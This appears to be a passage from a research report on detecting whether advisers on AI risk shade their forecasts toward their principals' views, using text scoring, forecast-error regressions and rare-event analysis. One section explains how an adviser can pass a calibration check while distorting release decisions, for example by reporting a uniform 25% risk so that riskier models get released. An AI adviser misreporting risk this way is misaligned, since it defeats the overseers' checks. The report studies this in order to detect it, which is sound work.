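| Method | Immigration fear | Negative advertising | Grandstanding |
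|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, pairwise comparisons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, probability-weighted ratings | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, a much smaller model, fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

People judge more reliably when they compare pairs, but for the language models, pairwise comparison worked no better than weighted ratings. The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Experts' direct ratings of the advertisements had a correlation of 0.85 with the scores from the pairwise human judgements.

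Scores can have a good rank correlation and still contain errors that matter for β. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, rating the advertisements without examples, ordered them almost equally well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. But Llama's typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for Qwen, because Llama's scores remained bunched together. If a scoring model gives every worried text an 8, its scores will not show an adviser shifting from mild concern to deep alarm under an alarmed principal.

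Licht and colleagues mainly tested models that are now well behind the best, and none of their texts concerned AI risk. Grandstanding was the hardest of their three qualities to score, and a hedged technical assessment is probably more like the texts scored for grandstanding than like an attack advertisement. Weighted ratings also require access to the model's probabilities, which companies often restrict. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface typically left out at least one of the nine probabilities for more than 90% of texts.

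### Arguments about AI risk

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed interviews from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third reconciled their answers. The models also labelled each conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on its topic. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Of 120 conclusions about employment, 36 were pessimistic and 66 optimistic.

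Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. Language models can evidently follow what people claim about AI risk in long, rambling conversations. But the study's three labels form a coarse scale and apply to conclusions, so no speaker gets an overall score. The study also does not record who advised whom, and it covers only what guests said in public, which may differ from what they believe or tell an employer. It could help estimate some principals' positions, since chief executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI appear as guests, but it cannot show whether anyone bent their assessments toward those positions.

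The study also found that pessimists supported their conclusions with slightly more premises than optimists did, averaging 5.85 against 5.47. A scoring model that treated long, elaborate arguments as a sign of alarm would therefore be right slightly more often than chance on these texts, but it would misclassify any adviser who argues at length that a system is safe.

Comments on government proposals would suit this purpose better in some ways. For example, the comments that companies and campaign groups sent to the US government for its 2025 AI Action Plan all answer the same request, and each has a date and a named sender. But these are also lobbying documents, and a company that believes the danger is serious may still play it down to avoid regulation. Its comment is therefore better evidence of what it wants officials to believe than of what it tells its own staff.

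### One scale or several

The economists' scores ran from left to right, and most American economists who donate or sign petitions fit somewhere on that line. Views about AI risk are harder to place on one scale. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and asked whether one person could hold both. They found direct conflict in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% on employment and 26% on AI's effects on human relationships, where supposed opponents were often talking about different things. Carvão and colleagues score each AI policy document separately on five goals, which are safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. However, these scores measure how much a document concerns each goal, and a document can discuss safety at length without rating the danger high.

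Averaging scores across questions can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a company leader scores 80 on the long-run danger of AI and 20 on the danger of the company's current model, while an adviser's honest views score 50 on both. On a combined scale they both score 50, so the gap between them is zero and β is undefined. On separate scales they differ by 30 points in opposite directions, and a researcher can check whether the adviser's reports rise on long-run danger and fall on the current model. That pattern would be quite strong evidence of bending toward the leader's views, since few other explanations predict it.

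### Topic, circularity and the scorer's own leanings

A scorer can mistake topic for position more easily with AI risk advisers than with economists. Economists mostly choose what they study, but principals often choose what their advisers write about. A funder worried about engineered pandemics commissions reports on engineered pandemics, and a company interested in productivity commissions reports on productivity. The pandemic reports will contain far more frightening words, even if all the advisers hold identical views. A scorer who ignores topic would count this difference as advisers agreeing with their principals. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing texts that answer the same question, or at least by scoring texts within topics, as Jelveh and colleagues did.

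An adviser's report may contain no probabilities, in which case the researcher has to score its text. The measurement becomes circular if the researcher also takes a second quantity in the formula from the same report. If that quantity is the adviser's honest estimate, *r* and *m* are equal and β is zero whatever the adviser did. If it is the principal's view, perhaps because the report summarises that view, β is 1. Jelveh and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their main analysis by predicting each economist's politics from papers written before the estimate in question.

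A language model used for scoring may have leanings too. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on congressional bills, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal answers on some topics offset strongly conservative answers on others. The models were also very consistent when asked the same question again, so repeating a question will not expose a leaning. The study measured the positions that models state, and a model with a strong opinion might still judge other people's texts fairly. Still, the results suggest checking a scoring model for leanings topic by topic.

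A scoring model that adds the same amount to every score does not affect β, because the error cancels out of both distances. An error that depends on who wrote the text can distort β. If the model recognises the author as an employee of a company known for its alarm about AI, and scores the text as more alarmed for that reason, it moves the report toward the principal and measures bending that did not happen. Researchers can test for this by giving the model the same passage under different employers' names. Another problem in AI risk is that the developers of the scoring models are among the principals. Koçak and colleagues used an ensemble of models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which have a stake in how people perceive the danger.

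### Measurement error and its correction

Even an unbiased score contains random error, and that error distorts the estimate of β. Take the regression that estimates β from many cases. Let V be the variance of the true gaps between principals and honest estimates, and E the variance that scoring error adds. The reliability of the measured gap is V/(V + E), the share of its variation that is real. If the error is all in the principals' scores, the regression gives on average

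observed slope = β × V/(V + E)

Scoring noise spreads out the measured gaps without changing the reports, so the fitted line becomes flatter. Statisticians call this attenuation. With a reliability of 0.6, a true β of 0.25 appears as 0.15.

Error in the honest estimate is worse because that estimate enters both sides of the regression, which can make advisers seem to bend when they don't. If all the error were in the honest estimate, the same reliability of 0.6 would still reduce the slope from its true value of 0.25 to 0.15, but the error shared by both sides would add 0.4, for an observed slope of 0.55. A researcher who knew only the reliability could not tell whether the slope was too small or too large. One solution is to divide the adviser's earlier texts into two batches and use a different batch for each side of the regression. The errors are then unrelated, and the slope returns to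 0.15, which the researcher knows is too small.

The gap between principals' and advisers' scores is harder to measure reliably than the scores themselves when the two are positively correlated. Suppose both sets of scores have a reliability of 0.8 and equal spread, and they correlate at 0.5. The reliability of the gap is then (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If principals choose like-minded advisers and the correlation rises to 0.7, the gap's reliability drops to 0.33. This sorting therefore makes bending harder to measure as well as harder to identify.

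Jelveh and colleagues corrected for attenuation by randomly splitting each author's words into two halves and scoring each half. Random errors in the two halves are independent, so the researchers could use one score to correct for noise in the other (an instrumental-variables estimate). In their table the slope rises from 0.21 to 0.569, but their text describes the corrected slopes as generally about 20% larger. If noise explained the whole difference, the table would imply a reliability of about 0.37 and the text about 0.83, so the size of the correction is quite uncertain. The standard error of the corrected slope, 0.241, is also nearly three times the original one. Splitting doesn't remove errors that both halves share, such as scoring an author as right-leaning because they write about finance.

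A hand-coded sample can catch such errors. Experts score a random selection of the texts without knowing who wrote them or how the machine scored them, and the researcher regresses the experts' scores on the machine's. If a 10-point difference in machine scores goes with a difference of only 6 points in the experts' scores, the machine scores exaggerate differences, and the researcher can shrink them to match. In the example above, that raises the slope from 0.15 to 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. If a 10-point difference goes with a 10-point difference, the machine scores need no correction, even though individual scores contain errors. This can happen when a model has already pulled uncertain predictions toward the average, and dividing by the reliability would then overstate β.

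The correction increases the slope and its standard error together, so it does not strengthen the evidence against zero. If the uncorrected slope is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10, the corrected slope is 0.25 with a standard error of at least 0.17. The factor of 0.6 is also an estimate. If it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the corrected slope could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.21, before allowing for other uncertainty. The hand-coded sample should also include enough texts from each type of principal to correct the scores for each type separately. Otherwise, if a machine scores campaigners' prose accurately but scores the cautious wording of company reports as reassurance, company advisers would appear to bend when only their house style differs.

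## Checking forecasts against later outcomes

Once a question resolves, researchers can compare the adviser's forecast with a measure of the truth that comes from neither the adviser nor the principal. They still cannot see the adviser's honest estimate, but they can test for one of its properties. If the adviser made the best use of the available evidence, including any evidence in the principal's view, nothing known at the time should predict the direction of the adviser's errors. If the adviser tends to understate risk for a dismissive principal and overstate it for an alarmed one, the adviser was probably bending.

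### The forecast-error regression

The usual starting point is a regression that the economists Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed in 1969. Researchers collect many forecasts *r* and outcomes *y* and fit the line

y = a + b·r

Unbiased forecasts give an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1, so that outcomes average 30 after forecasts of 30 and 60 after forecasts of 60. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, ran this regression on forecasts going back to 1999. For forecasts made four quarters ahead, the intercept was 1.56 and the slope 0.42, so when the bank forecast one point more inflation, inflation was on average only 0.42 points higher. The average error at that horizon was still only 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero, because high forecasts tended to be too high and low forecasts too low, and these errors cancelled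 out.

To find bending, researchers have to show that forecasters' errors change with the principal's position, preferably among forecasters who faced the same questions at the same time. An average error is not evidence of bending. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted AI systems' scores between 2021 and 2023 on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Both groups badly underestimated progress. If one of these forecasters had advised a principal who expected slow progress, the errors would have been in the direction of the principal's view, even though forecasters with no such principal made the same mistake. A forecaster who had bent toward an alarmed principal's expectation of rapid progress would have looked unusually accurate.

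They can do this by adding the principal's view, *P*, to the analysis. The forecast error is y − r. The outcome equals the honest estimate plus a surprise *u* that nobody could have predicted, so y = m + u. Substituting the definition of bending, r = m + β(P − m), gives

y − r = −β(P − m) + u

The honest estimate is still in this equation, but the same definition implies that P − m = (P − r)/(1 − β). Therefore

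y − r = −[β/(1 − β)] × (P − r) + u

Researchers can observe both the error on the left and the gap P − r on the right. In the worked case, the adviser honestly believes 30%, the principal's estimate is 10%, and the adviser reports 25%. The gap is −15 points. With a β of 0.25 the slope is −1/3, so the error should average +5 points, meaning that the harm happens five points more often than the adviser said. Researchers who find a slope of −1/3 can then calculate β as (1/3)/(4/3) = 0.25.

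Checking forecasts against outcomes also separates honest deference from bending, which is hard to do by comparing texts alone. The honest estimate already gives the principal's view, *P*, the weight it deserves. If an adviser defers by exactly that amount, the adviser's errors will be uncorrelated with *P*, however closely the adviser and principal agree.

The report appears on both sides of the regression. If an adviser carelessly reports two points too much, the error and the gap both fall by two points, which pushes the slope upward and hides bending. Researchers can avoid this problem by regressing the error on *P* alone. The slope is then −β if honest estimates are unrelated to principals' views. If they are related, through sorting or shared evidence, the slope is closer to zero. For example, if honest estimates rise by 0.4 points for every point in *P*, a β of 0.25 gives a slope of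 −0.15.

### The price of a small shift

One might hope that advisers who know their forecasts will be scored would stop shading them. Scoring hardly deters it. If an adviser believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right is the unavoidable penalty for uncertainty, and the second is the added penalty for shading, which is 0.0025 for an adviser who shades 30% to 25%. If the principal paid $1,000 for each question, reduced in proportion to the Brier score, the adviser would give up $2.50 on average. Because the added penalty is the square of the amount shaded, the first percentage point adds only 0.0001, while the fifth adds 0.0009. An adviser who gains even slightly from each point of agreement will therefore shade at least a little. An adviser who gives squared distance from the principal's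 view one third as much weight as squared distance from the truth will have a β of 0.25.

Small shifts are also hard to detect. If an event has a 30% chance, its outcome, coded 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. To detect an average error of δ with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.21/δ²

independent questions. For a five-point shift that is about 660.

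| Report by an adviser who believes 30% | Expected Brier cost per question | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0025 | 660 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 165 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 42 |

Comparing Brier scores is a weaker test than checking how often the forecast events happen. Researchers would need about 2,640 questions to show that an adviser who reports 25% scores worse than one who reports 30%, four times as many as they need to show that the events happen more than 25% of the time.

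Even 660 questions reveal only an average error, which could have nothing to do with the principal. The study can check this by comparing the adviser's errors under two principals with different views. Suppose the adviser believes 30%. It answers half the questions for a principal who believes 10%, and reports 25%, and the other half for a principal who believes 50%, and reports 35%. The errors differ by ten points, and 660 questions in total are still enough. If the second principal believes 30%, the adviser reports 30%, so the errors differ by only five points and the study needs about 2,640 questions.

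These figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI usually aren't. If progress is faster than expected, dozens of forecasts about benchmarks will miss in the same direction. With a correlation of just 0.05 between every pair of outcomes, 660 questions give an estimate of the average error only as precise as 19 independent questions would, and adding more questions could never make it as precise as more than 20 would. Comparing advisers who answered the same questions removes much of this shared error.

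The available records are far smaller than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 38 resolved questions, out of 172, from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. They covered renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons as well as AI. Even if the 38 questions were independent, a test using them would detect a five-point shift about one time in ten, and could reliably detect only average shifts of about 21 points or more.

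*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can be calibrated on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. These tournaments would provide many more outcomes to check forecasts against. But catastrophes are too rare to score forecasts of them. If advisers bend their forecasts least on questions that will soon resolve, as the theories of reputation predict, unbiased forecasts of milestones would be weak evidence that the same advisers' forecasts of catastrophe are unbiased.

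### Forecast errors under Republican and Democratic presidents

Economists have decades of numerical forecasts with known outcomes, and some have checked whether the errors vary with politics. Gandrud and Grafström (2015), in *Inflated Expectations*, studied the inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates. Between 1969 and 2007, forecasts made two quarters ahead were on average 11% too low under Republican presidents and 13% too high under Democrats, measured as a percentage of actual inflation. Across both parties, the forecasts were on average 4% too low, which looks almost unbiased because the errors partly cancel.

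The difference remained when Gandrud and Grafström controlled for government spending, recessions, unemployment and changes in interest rates. With those held at average values, they estimated that forecasts were 12% too low under Republicans and 18% too high under Democrats. The difference also remained when they left out any single presidential term or any one Federal Reserve chair's tenure. The errors did not grow as elections approached, as they should have if the staff had been trying to help a favoured party. The researchers concluded that the staff were relying on a rule of thumb that Democratic presidents bring higher inflation.

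This is strong evidence that experts' errors can vary with who is in power, but it isn't a pure test of bending toward a principal. The staff's principal is the committee, not the president. A Democratic president also wouldn't have been pleased to hear that inflation was about to rise, so if anything the staff's errors ran against what the White House wanted. The sample's 135 quarters include only two Democratic presidents, Jimmy Carter and Bill Clinton, and anything else that set their years apart could contribute to the gap.

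Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied private forecasters using a *Wall Street Journal* survey that names each forecaster. According to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025), they used data from 1986 to 2023 and identified forecasters' parties from campaign donations, voter registration and employment history. When a Republican was president, Republican forecasters predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more GDP growth than Democratic forecasters, a gap equal to 10–15% of average growth. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made similar predictions.

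The researchers used a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how the gap between the two groups changed when the presidency changed hands. A forecaster who is always gloomy therefore doesn't affect the result, and neither does a recession that surprises everyone. In an earlier draft with the same title, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) matched about 76 of 147 forecasters to a party and looked closely at the months around two elections. Democratic forecasters became relatively more optimistic after Barack Obama's victory in 2008, and Republican forecasters did after Donald Trump's in 2016.

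A gap between the groups' forecasts doesn't show which group is wrong, so Kay and colleagues compared the forecasts with outcomes. Republican forecasters were less accurate under Republican presidents, so at least part of their optimism was a mistake. The pattern appeared for GDP growth but not for inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues explain this with a model in which forecasters combine noisy data with prior beliefs shaped by their politics. GDP is harder to predict, so forecasters give their priors more weight. If the same is true of AI risk, where the evidence is even noisier, advisers' prior beliefs should matter most on the questions that are hardest to check against outcomes.

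These forecasters worked in the private sector and did not report to the president, so this study isn't a pure test either. The Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, which suggests that they sincerely expected tax cuts to raise growth. A Republican administration that hired them would have received forecasts that matched its hopes and later proved too high, even though the advisers believed what they reported. This kind of sorting can look just like bending in the forecast-error regression, because the advisers' sincere mistakes vary with the principal who hires them.

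### Official forecasts of growth and budgets

Government forecasters are a closer case, because their principal has an obvious interest in the forecast. A government that expects strong growth and a shrinking deficit can avoid raising taxes or cutting spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. Forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Growth forecasts were too high by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points at the same horizons. The US and British governments repeatedly predicted that their deficits would disappear, and their three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the actual deficits.

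An average error could reflect a general human tendency toward optimism, so Frankel also compared governments with different incentives. The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact capped euro members' deficits at 3% of GDP, which gave them a further reason to forecast small deficits. Their budget forecasts two years ahead were more optimistic than other countries' by 0.92% of GDP, with a standard error of 0.33. The extra optimism was concentrated in booms, growing by about half a percent of GDP for every 1% that output was above trend. The average difference between euro members and other countries was smaller at one and three years ahead, and could have been due to chance.

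The period included the financial crisis of 2008, which few official or private forecasters foresaw. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, allowed for this by matching official forecasts to private ones made within three months of them. Two years ahead, official budget forecasts were too optimistic by 0.66% of GDP and private ones by 0.49%. Private forecasters therefore shared about three quarters of the official error. The remaining 0.17% of GDP was statistically significant but much smaller than the raw error.

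Their most telling evidence is that between 1999 and 2007, euro governments rarely forecast a deficit just above the 3% limit and often forecast one just below it. Neither private forecasts for the same countries nor the actual deficits showed such a break at 3%. General optimism would have made all the forecasts too rosy, but it would not have clustered them just below the governments' limit. Where an official budget forecast was one point more optimistic than the private forecast, it proved 0.93 points too optimistic a year later. So when the two disagreed, the private forecast was usually closer to the truth. This relationship was weaker for two-year forecasts and unclear for growth forecasts.

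Even here, the adviser's own judgment is hard to isolate, because a published budget forecast may be the work of career economists or a target that ministers chose. Frankel acknowledges that officials may knowingly publish an ambitious plan that later slips. The data cannot show whether economists shaded their estimates or ministers overruled them. The way forecasting is organized may matter. Chile insulated its official forecasters from politicians in 2000, and its budget forecasts have shown no optimism, even in booms. But Chile is only one country, and it is unusually dependent on copper.

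The Bank of Korea is also useful because the principal's position is a published number. The bank sets an inflation target, which was 3% until 2015 and has been 2% since, and its own staff forecast inflation. Seong and Lee found no significant average error at any horizon. But one and three quarters ahead, forecasts made when inflation was below the target were too high on average, and those made when it was above were too low, so both leaned toward the target. The three-quarter result rests on only 25 forecasts. Bending would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the bank's policies would bring inflation back to target sooner than they did. A central bank's forecasts may also influence inflation, just as a warning about AI may prevent the harm it predicts.

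### Forecasters who fear one kind of error more

Bias can be rational if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an adviser thinks that AI systems will acquire a dangerous skill between 10 and 30 months from now, with every date equally likely. The average is 20 months. If each month of being caught unprepared is three times as bad as a month of preparing too early, the best single forecast is 15 months, the date with a 25% chance that the skill arrives sooner. Over many such questions, the adviser's forecasts will be five months too early on average and so appear alarmist, even though the adviser never thought about any principal's opinion.

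Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, applied this reasoning to the Federal Reserve. Its inflation forecasts seemed to be systematically too low from the end of 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too high from then until mid-1998. They also seemed to lack information that commercial forecasters had, which looks irrational. In the working-paper version, Capistrán inferred from the errors that inflation above the target was worse for the Federal Reserve than inflation below it after Volcker arrived, and that the reverse was true before him. Once Capistrán allowed for this, the forecasts looked rational.

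These dates also complicate the finding about presidents, because part of the difference between the parties may come from when their presidents governed. Most of Clinton's time in office fell within the years of over-prediction, while Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford governed during the years of under-prediction. Gandrud and Grafström observed that the staff often overestimated inflation under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, which fits the pattern by era better than the pattern by party. Carter's term fits the party pattern better, since the staff rarely underestimated inflation in those years.

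The objection applies well beyond the Federal Reserve. According to Kay and colleagues, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2008) found that standard tests of rationality can fail if forecasters are even slightly more averse to one kind of error than the other. The tests then have little ability to distinguish these forecasters from irrational ones.

Forecast errors can partly distinguish bending from an adviser's fear of missing a danger. If that fear is constant, the error it causes stays the same when the principal changes, so it shifts the intercept of the forecast-error regression but not the slope. This error also grows with uncertainty. In the example, if the possible dates ran from 0 to 40 months, the average would still be 20 but the forecast would fall to 10. The error from bending depends on the distance between the adviser's views and the principal's, and need not change with uncertainty.

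The reply fails if the consequences of forecasting errors change along with the principal, as they may have done when Volcker arrived. An adviser whose new principal punishes missed dangers severely has reason to report higher risks, whatever the principal believes. If this principal puts the risk at 10%, and an adviser who believes it is 30% reports 40% to be safe, the formula gives a β of −0.5, as if the adviser were defying the principal. Researchers should therefore record separately what a principal believes and which mistakes the principal fears. Principals could help by asking for a probability, or for a full range of outcomes with their probabilities, and adding any margin of safety themselves when they make the decision.

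### Passing a calibration test while shading

An adviser who knows that someone will check the record can also slant forecasts in ways the check does not detect. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, analyse an expert who knows the true probabilities and issues a forecast each period. A decision-maker who knows nothing about the subject compares past forecasts with outcomes. As long as the forecasts have been calibrated, the decision-maker believes the next one and acts on it. Otherwise the expert is penalised.

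Rain forecasts illustrate the test. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, an honest forecaster says 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% instead will fail the test, because it rains on only 80% of the first group of days and on 20% of the second. But a forecaster who mixes the two groups and says only 60% or 40% can pass. If two thirds of the days with a 60% forecast follow a wet day and one third follow a dry one, it will rain on 60% of them.

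As in this example, an expert who must pass the test over the long run can depart from honest forecasts only by merging them into groups and reporting each group's average (a "mean-preserving contraction"). By the main theorem, if the penalty is high enough and the process is statistically stable, the expert does exactly as well as someone who could make a binding promise in advance about what to reveal and what to blur. Economists call the problem of choosing that promise Bayesian persuasion.

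An adviser can be perfectly calibrated and still distort many decisions. Suppose a company releases an AI model only if its adviser puts the chance of some harm below 30%. Half of the company's models carry a 10% risk and half a 40% risk, and only the adviser can tell them apart. An adviser who wants every model released can report 25% each time. On average, 25 out of 100 models will cause the harm, so the adviser is perfectly calibrated. Honest reports would have led the company to hold back the 40% models, preventing 20 of those 25 cases.

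The calibration test still limits the adviser, who can't lower every report. An adviser who always says 25% when the evidence supports 30% will eventually fail the test, though it may take 660 questions. The adviser can understate the risk of some models only by overstating the risk of others. Jain and Perchet also show that a decision-maker who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as they would by repeating any single action. The company in the example does no worse than if it had released everything without advice, but it gets no benefit from the adviser's knowledge.

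The forecast-error regression can catch what a calibration test misses because it uses information other than the forecasts. In the example, harm is 15 percentage points more frequent than reported among the riskier models and 15 points less frequent among the safer ones. Any recorded measure that separates the two groups, such as an outside laboratory's test results, will predict the errors. The principal's position will also predict them if the company was most dismissive about the models that were in fact riskiest. Honest reports would also have a better average Brier score, 0.165 compared with 0.1875 for the uniform 25%, but researchers would need to compare the second figure with the score of a forecaster who better separated riskier models from safer ones to recognise it as poor.

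Calibration is even weaker as a test of knowledge. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a person who knows nothing about a subject can pass a calibration test, whatever happens, by randomizing their forecasts in a suitable way. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) explains that the same problem affects every test based only on outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that avoids the problem by requiring the expert to submit a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible course of events. An ignorant expert who picks a theory at random will fail this test under some of those courses of events.

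No one could write down such a theory for AI risk, but a principal could ask an adviser for a small part of one. Before a model is tested, for example, the adviser could state what risk they will report if it passes and what risk if it fails. An adviser who has committed to 10% and 40% can't later report 25% in both cases without someone noticing. Studies of old forecasts are less vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, since few advisers writing years ago would have known which test a researcher would later apply.

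## Forecasts of rare events

No AI catastrophe has happened, so every forecast of one that has come due has had the same outcome. The forecast-error regression therefore can't show whether an adviser's errors vary with the principal's views. Dismissive forecasts also score very well, whether or not the evidence supported them.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest on threats to humanity, shows how weak the evidence from a non-event is. The median superforecaster gave AI about a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3%. If humanity survives, the lower forecast will have given that outcome a probability of 99.6% and the higher one a probability of 97%. The evidence then favours the lower forecast by a factor of

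0.996/0.97 ≈ 1.03

If humanity survived, a researcher who started with even odds between the two forecasts would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one. The researcher would need to see 114 independent worlds survive to favour it by 20 to 1. Extinction would favour the higher forecast by 7.5 to 1, but almost no one would be alive to record the result.

The blog Astral Codex Ten argued that participants understood this, so money and credit gave them little reason to adjust such small numbers. By the same reasoning, an adviser would lose little by bending such numbers toward its principal's views.

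Repeated risks provide more data, but not nearly enough. Suppose each new AI model has a 1% chance of causing some serious harm, and an adviser reports 0.5%. With the same standards as before (80% power and a 5% significance level), the number of independent models needed to detect the shift is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.01 × 0.99/0.005² ≈ 3,100

In that many trials, about 31 disasters should happen, but the adviser's reports imply only 15 or 16. To detect that an adviser has halved a small probability, a researcher needs enough trials to expect about 31 disasters, which is about 31,000 trials when the probability is 0.1%. Detecting that an adviser has halved 30% takes only 73 trials. If 100 models were released and none caused the harm, the evidence would favour 0.5% over 1% by only 1.7 to 1. With the earlier payment of $1,000 per question, reporting 0.5% instead of 1% would cost the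 adviser an average of 2.5 cents.

### Judging advisers after disasters

People usually evaluate forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people without a public warning. The scientists were cleared three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case and the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis to introduce a statistical problem. If forecasters know they will be judged only after disasters, their best strategy is to always predict disaster.

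Suppose 100 AI models each have a 5% chance of causing some harm, and five of them cause it. One adviser had reported 5% for every model and another had reported 60%. On the five disasters alone, the honest adviser has a Brier score of 0.90 and the exaggerator has a much better 0.16. On all 100 models, the honest adviser has 0.05 and the exaggerator has 0.35.

Lerch and colleagues showed the same reversal by simulating forecasts of a quantity. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, while another added a large constant to every forecast. The second forecaster's average squared error was about ten times as large overall (6.96 compared with 0.67), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 compared with 2.12). The reversal disappeared when outcomes were easy to predict, so it should be worst in fields like AI risk, where outcomes are hard to predict.

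A study of bending that gathered past assessments after a disaster would tend to find that advisers with alarmed principals had been right, even if those advisers had bent their assessments and everyone else had reported honestly. For AI catastrophes, researchers currently have the opposite problem, because they can observe only cases without a catastrophe, where an adviser who always forecasts 0% gets a perfect score.

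To test an adviser fairly, researchers should group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why with supermarket sales. Any item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, because nobody predicts negative sales, so looking only at unsold items makes even a perfect forecaster seem too optimistic. Similarly, anyone who gave a disaster less than a 100% chance will seem to have underestimated it once it happens. Researchers should therefore measure the adviser's calibration over all the cases, whether or not harm followed. To look for bending, they can also divide the cases by the principal's view, which is also known before the outcome.

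Giving disasters extra weight in the score doesn't solve the problem. If a disaster counts ten times as much as a non-event, an adviser who believes 1% gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 9.2%. For quantities such as deaths or financial losses, some scoring rules emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. The adviser gives a probability for every possible size of loss, and the forecasts for large losses are scored in every case, even when little or nothing was lost. In the simulation, the exaggerator again came last under such a rule. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends the idea to single-number forecasts.

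These rules remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they can't make up for missing data. Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores were generally no better than tests based on ordinary scores at telling good forecasts from bad ones. Researchers who can't wait for 31 disasters need another kind of evidence, and each available substitute depends on an extra assumption.

### Nearer and commoner events

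The most obvious substitute is a precursor, an event related to the catastrophe that comes sooner or happens more often. Researchers can use precursors to judge whose estimates of catastrophe to trust, assuming that people who forecast the near future well also forecast the distant future well. They can also use precursors to estimate β, assuming that an adviser who bends forecasts of precursors also bends forecasts of catastrophe.

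The tournament tested the first assumption. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
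| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 resolved questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

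The institute then compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore does little to help researchers decide whether 0.4% or 3% is closer to the honest estimate.

A weak relationship could still exist, because 38 questions measure forecasting skill poorly. Random error reduces a correlation to its true value multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If that reliability were 0.2, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13. A sample of 169 people would fail to detect a correlation that small more than half the time. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts regard the repeated underestimates of AI since 2022 as one big correlated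 failure.

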